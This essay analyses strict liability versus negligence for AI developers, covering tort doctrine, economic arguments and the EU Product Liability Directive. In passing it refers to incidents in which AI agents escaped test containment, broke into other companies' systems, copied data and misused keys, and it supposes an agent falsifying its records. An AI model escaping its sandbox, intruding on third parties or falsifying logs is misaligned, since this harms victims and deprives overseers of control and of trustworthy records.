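A developer that took reasonable steps would not be guilty of the offence Australia is considering. Some American legal scholars want to rule out that defence in lawsuits over harm by AI systems. Under their proposals, a developer whose agent broke into another company's systems would owe compensation even if its containment had been excellent. Regulators could still consider the developer's safeguards when setting a penalty, because the proposed strict liability concerns who pays for the victim's loss.

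### What Porcaro and Weil propose

Eight days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, proposed applying an existing rule of American law to AI developers. Under that rule, anyone who carries out an "ultrahazardous" activity, such as blasting with dynamite, must pay for the resulting harm regardless of precautions. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, starts from developers' own statements that their models are getting better at breaking into computers and that guardrails will stay imperfect, so some risk will remain however careful the developer is.

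He would let a victim recover the whole loss from either the company hosting the model or the one using it. This rule would have helped the organisations that Claude broke into, which could not know whether Anthropic or Irregular had left the connection open. He also sees a practical advantage, because jurors would not have to use cutting-edge research to decide what counts as reasonable containment. They also would not have to estimate the risk as it stood before the incident, so hindsight bias would matter much less.

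Gabriel Weil, another American law professor, made a broader case before any of these incidents. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) combines strict liability with compulsory insurance and larger punitive damages. He was due to present the same combination in a talk in February 2026 (Harvard College, 2026).

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil objects to negligence mainly because courts examine too little of what a defendant did. Weil points out that when a driver hits somebody with a large SUV, the court considers whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a big car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. A court would likewise check whether a developer had carried out the usual safety tests, but probably not whether it should have trained the model at all. Weil thinks the usual precautions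 may be inadequate because researchers do not yet know how to make advanced AI reliably do what its developers intend.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) would apply strict liability only to systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous, and would exempt any that were provably safe. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, goes further than Porcaro and Weil by proposing strict-liability criminal offences for developers. These offences would omit the "reasonable steps" in Australia's draft.

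### Reservoirs and dynamite

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held John Rylands liable, even though he was not at fault, after water from a reservoir on his land burst through an abandoned mine shaft and flooded Thomas Fletcher's nearby coal mines. In English law, the rule from this case now applies to people who bring something onto their land that would be dangerous if it escaped, and whose use of the land is "non-natural". Shavell (2018) writes in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that "non-natural" mostly means a use that creates an unusually high risk.

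English courts treat *Rylands* as a rule about damage to neighbouring land. An agent that gets out of its sandbox resembles the escaped water in some ways, but copying a database over the internet does not damage anybody's land. The rule would help Services Australia even less, because strict liability of this kind has almost no role in Australian law.

American courts developed their own version, mostly in cases about explosives. In November 1962, contractors digging a tunnel in Brooklyn set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a garage owned by Ann Spano, who sued them for wrecking it. She did not try to prove that they had been careless. New York's highest court held in 1969 that she did not have to, though it sent the case back to settle whether the blast had caused the damage. In the *Spano v. Perini* opinion, which Open Casebook's *Modern Strict Liability* reproduces, the judges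 accepted that blasting is lawful and useful. They saw the dispute as being about whether the blaster or an innocent neighbour should bear its cost. The same fairness argument supports Porcaro's proposal, because OpenAI ran its hacking tests to learn about its own models, and Hugging Face had no part in that decision.

### Whether testing a hacking agent is abnormally dangerous

American lawyers now usually call such activities "abnormally dangerous". Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everybody involved takes reasonable care, and is not "one of common usage". The previous edition, which many courts still follow, lists six factors for a judge to weigh, including whether the place was suitable and whether the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community.

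After July 2026, a developer could not easily argue that a containment breach was unforeseeable. Whether the risk is highly significant depends on what the court counts as the activity. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, a set of teaching notes, gives the example of a farmer who burns straw on his field, where such fires escape about 10% of the time even with every reasonable precaution. A single run of a hacking test is much safer, but developers run thousands of these tests, and a court could reasonably treat the whole series as the activity.

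The condition of physical harm is harder to meet, as Porcaro concedes. Courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to injuries and property damage, whereas the agents mostly copied data and misused keys. A claimant could argue that the tests are abnormally dangerous because a more capable agent might shut down a hospital. Even if that argument succeeded, the older *Restatement* makes the developer strictly liable only for the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. A company that had lost only data might therefore not recover, even though a patient injured in a shutdown could. A state legislature could solve this by passing a statute that explicitly covers data loss.

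The July attack is also a poor example of a risk that remains after reasonable care. In 1979 a railway tank car leaked about 5,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, near Chicago. The railway that ran the yard spent $981,022.75 on the cleanup and sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner refused to impose strict liability because careful maintenance of the car would have prevented the leak. He reasoned that the threat of a negligence claim is enough of a deterrent when care can prevent an accident and a court can tell that it was lacking.

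Porcaro calls OpenAI's case "a perfect example" because the company tested an advanced model with few safeguards. By Posner's reasoning, the lack of safeguards makes it a better example of negligence. Claude's break-ins are even weaker support for liability regardless of care, because somebody could have found the open connection in minutes. To support the proposal, Porcaro needs a breach that happened even though the developer had taken care to isolate the test properly.

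Posner's model case for strict liability helps him more. In *Guille v. Swan* (1822), a balloonist landed in a New York vegetable garden, and the crowd that rushed to help him trampled the plants. Nobody at the time could land a balloon precisely, so he had not been careless, but he still had to pay for the damage. If containment is now as undeveloped as ballooning was then, careful developers will have accidents too. That reason for strict liability would weaken as containment improved.

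Few companies test powerful hacking agents with their filters off, so the activity probably still counts as uncommon. It could become common, because ordinary businesses already pay people to attack their networks and could give that work to agents. Shavell, a Harvard economist, thinks it is a mistake to require that an activity be uncommon. He argues that one company's blasting is no safer because other companies also blast, and that exempting common activities exempts those that cause the most accidents. He looked at the law of many other countries and found no similar exemption.

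Under the older list, the place matters because the balloonist would have done less harm over open country. For an AI developer, the equivalent is a network with no route to the internet. Posner also stressed that the law classifies activities rather than substances, so transporting a poison may be abnormally dangerous even if making it is not. Illinois Courts cite a case in which making PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals, fell outside the doctrine. "Advanced AI" is therefore too broad a category, since it includes meal-planning chatbots. Testing an unfiltered hacking agent on a computer that can reach the internet is a much better candidate for the doctrine.

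### Shavell's argument about how much to do

The main economic case for strict liability is that it gives people a reason to limit how often they do something dangerous, as well as to do it carefully. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, gives the example of driving. Even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians. Under a negligence rule they owe nothing for those accidents, so they have no financial reason to consider them when deciding whether to go for a drive.

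Suppose a developer plans a series of hacking tests and will take every precaution a court would require. It expects to earn $1 million from the tests after paying for those precautions. Even with the precautions, the tests carry $2 million of expected harm to other people, meaning the average loss if the developer ran such a series many times.

| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's earnings | $1 million | $1 million |
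| Expected payments to victims | $0 | $2 million |
| Developer's expected result | $1 million gain | $1 million loss |

Under negligence the developer goes ahead, although the tests do $1 million more harm than good. Under strict liability it has to cancel them or find a safer way to get the results. It might, for instance, run only the most informative quarter of the tests. If these produced $700,000 of the earnings and a quarter of the expected harm, they would be worth running:

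$700,000 − $500,000 = $200,000

A negligence rule would also let the developer run the other three quarters, which would earn the developer another $300,000 and impose $1.5 million of expected harm on other people.

A judge could in theory find that a developer had carelessly run too many tests. This would be easier than deciding whether somebody had driven too many miles, because the developer has a record of every run. But the judge would also need to know how much the developer expected to learn from each test. Strict liability lets the developer decide how many tests to run, since it has the best information.

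Shavell makes a similar point about precautions that courts rarely see. A construction firm might keep using an old crane because nobody could easily prove it needed a new one. A developer might put its least experienced staff in charge of containment for the same reason. Under strict liability, both companies benefit from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, even if a court would not have noticed its absence.

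Strict liability can also make victims less careful, because they expect compensation. Shavell assumes that courts would reduce or refuse compensation for careless victims, and the *Restatement (Third)* does reduce it.

### When the harm is larger than the company

A company cannot pay out more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines how this limit affects the behaviour of people and firms that could cause more harm than they could pay for.

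Take a start-up with $50 million in assets and a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, but the start-up can expect to pay only a twentieth of that:

1% × $50 million = $500,000

A safeguard that costs $400,000 and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm to other people by $5 million. Under strict liability, it would save the start-up only $250,000 in expected payments, so the company would not buy it. Under negligence, the start-up would buy it if that was all the law required, because taking due care would remove its entire $500,000 in expected payments. Negligence can therefore encourage more care than strict liability when a company has limited assets. A regulator with the power to order the safeguard in advance could do so regardless of the company's assets.

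Governments can require dangerous businesses to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. When they cannot, insurance weakens the incentive to take care, because insurers pay for accidents but cannot charge careless customers more. Both requirements can also shut out small companies whose work is worthwhile. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which draws on the history of nuclear power, accepts that liability would make it harder to enter the AI industry, but notes that some scholars expect a few companies to dominate it anyway.

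Weil would require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. Before training a model, a developer would have to persuade an insurer that its plans were safe enough. He rejects the American approach to nuclear accidents, which caps what operators owe, because a cap removes the reason to prevent losses above it.

For disasters too large to insure, Weil wants courts to charge developers earlier, when a smaller incident reveals the danger. Suppose 100 small incidents happen for every catastrophe, and a catastrophe would do $500 billion of harm that nobody could pay for. Each small incident would then carry punitive damages of

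$500 billion ÷ 100 = $5 billion

If there were only ten small incidents for every catastrophe, the figure for each would be $50 billion, which might again be more than the developer could pay. Weil accepts that his method works badly when such warnings are rare.

It would also be difficult to apply to a case like the Hugging Face attack. The court would need to estimate how likely the same weaknesses were to cause far worse harm, and researchers have no settled method for that. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his paper, Weil acknowledges that American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct and have never based them on harm that did not happen. He thinks legislation is the more likely route.

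### The case for keeping the reasonableness test

Opponents of strict liability often point out that no model can be perfectly safe. A column in SC Media, a cybersecurity trade publication, argues that nobody can make a model that resists every attempt to trick it, and that a rule requiring this "would stop anything from shipping". Under the standard it proposes, developers would be responsible for failures they knew about or could have foreseen and chose not to address.

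Strict liability does not require perfection, though. Contractors use dynamite under the same rule and pay for the damage it causes. A developer could likewise release an imperfect model as long as it earned more than the likely cost of the harm. Weil replies that liability would hold back innovation only when the expected harm approached the benefits, and that at that point society should want developers to be cautious.

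This reply is weaker when the benefits go to other people. Suppose the tests that earn the developer $1 million also give the public $1.5 million worth of information about what AI can do. The tests are then worth $2.5 million, more than the $2 million of expected harm, but a strictly liable developer would still cancel them. Shavell recommends combining strict liability with a subsidy equal to the public benefit. A $1.5 million subsidy would leave the developer with a gain of $500,000, so it would run the tests. But the government would have to estimate the public benefit, which is at least as difficult as judging a safeguard. Strict liability would also have to cover released models, or a developer could avoid it by skipping the tests.

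The effect on disclosure is a more serious concern. Victims may learn of a break-in only because the developer searched its own records, as Anthropic did. Under strict liability, the developer would owe damages for every break-in it found this way, even if it had taken great care. Weil's punitive damages would strengthen the incentive to keep quiet, because the most alarming near misses would cost the most. He also acknowledges that developers might work to eliminate small incidents without doing much about catastrophic risk. He would therefore base punitive damages largely on how closely the risk of small incidents is connected to catastrophic risk.

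Supporters can answer that negligence rules also give careless developers a reason to hide incidents. Under strict liability, developers can explain an incident more safely once it is public, because admitting a mistake does not increase the compensation they owe. This helps only after somebody has disclosed the incident, so either system would still need a reporting duty.

The reasonableness test has also worked well when a company neglected a known risk. Illuminate and Capita had both received written warnings, and neither case required a regulator to settle a difficult scientific question. Much of the evidence about OpenAI is similar. Porcaro's argument is stronger for future breaches, in which a developer may have followed the best known methods and experts may disagree about whether those were good enough.

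Victims may also be unable to get the evidence to prove negligence. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), a court in Washington State held a carrier strictly liable after one of its petrol trucks exploded, partly because the explosion had destroyed any evidence of carelessness. An agent that falsifies its records could leave a victim in much the same position. But a court can instead require the developer to prove that it took care, as the CJEU did with data controllers, so that a careful developer could still avoid liability.

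*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that dynamite, though very dangerous, causes harm within predictable limits, while AI may not. This makes reasonable care harder to define. It also weakens Shavell's argument, because a developer that cannot estimate the expected harm cannot weigh it against its earnings. The paper also describes a compromise in which the government would certify AI systems. Companies that complied would be protected from most lawsuits, and the rest would be strictly liable. As with Ohio's safe harbour, how well this worked would depend on how good the standard was.

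Strict liability is most convincing for claims by outsiders against well-funded developers that test hacking agents without the agents' usual filters. This is a narrower group of cases than either scholar proposes. The developer controls the scale of the risk and can pay damages, while the victims get nothing directly from the test. Liability would still be a poor substitute for regulation where the possible harm exceeds the developer's assets. For the largest risks, three writers who regard lawsuits mainly as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrives have a better argument than Weil (2024), who disagrees with them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*.

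### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union already has a form of strict liability for products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products marketed or first put into service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI, as SC Media notes. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless.

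A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court considers, among other things, how people could be expected to use the product, whether it can keep learning after release, and whether it meets the relevant cybersecurity requirements. Part of the reasonableness test therefore returns, because the court must still decide how much safety people may expect. But the court judges the product rather than the manufacturer's conduct, so a developer that tested its agent thoroughly can still be liable for a dangerous flaw. The manufacturer generally escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though EU countries may remove this defence.

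The directive also helps claimants who lack evidence. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, if the claimant shows that they are likely. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* says that proposal included a rebuttable presumption of causation.

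Only people can claim under the revised directive, not companies, and only for certain losses:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm,
- damage to property other than the defective product itself, unless the owner uses the property exclusively for professional purposes, and
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally.

If a woman buys an AI agent to organise her files and it deletes her neighbour's family photographs from a shared drive, the neighbour could claim even though he never bought the agent. Hugging Face could not claim for its code, because it is a company and used the code professionally. If an agent only copied a person's medical records, that person would probably have no claim either, because copying does not destroy or corrupt data and the directive does not treat loss of privacy alone as damage. That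 person might have to use data protection law instead.

Victims would face another obstacle if the harm occurred during an internal test, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither marketed the product nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it for the first time in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A developer that tested an unreleased model in an American data centre would therefore have a strong defence, even if the agent destroyed a European's personal files. The outcome would be less clear for a test inside the EU, because the directive also counts a company as a manufacturer if it makes a product for its own use. The victim could argue that the test was the product's first commercial use, and the developer could reply that it was still developing the product.

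Victims whom the directive does not cover would have to rely on national law, which varies widely. In Germany, strict liability comes almost entirely from specific statutes. French courts hold people strictly liable for harm caused by things under their control. But according to a textbook that Shavell quotes, a "thing" is a physical object, so a French court would have to extend the rule considerably to cover an escaped agent.
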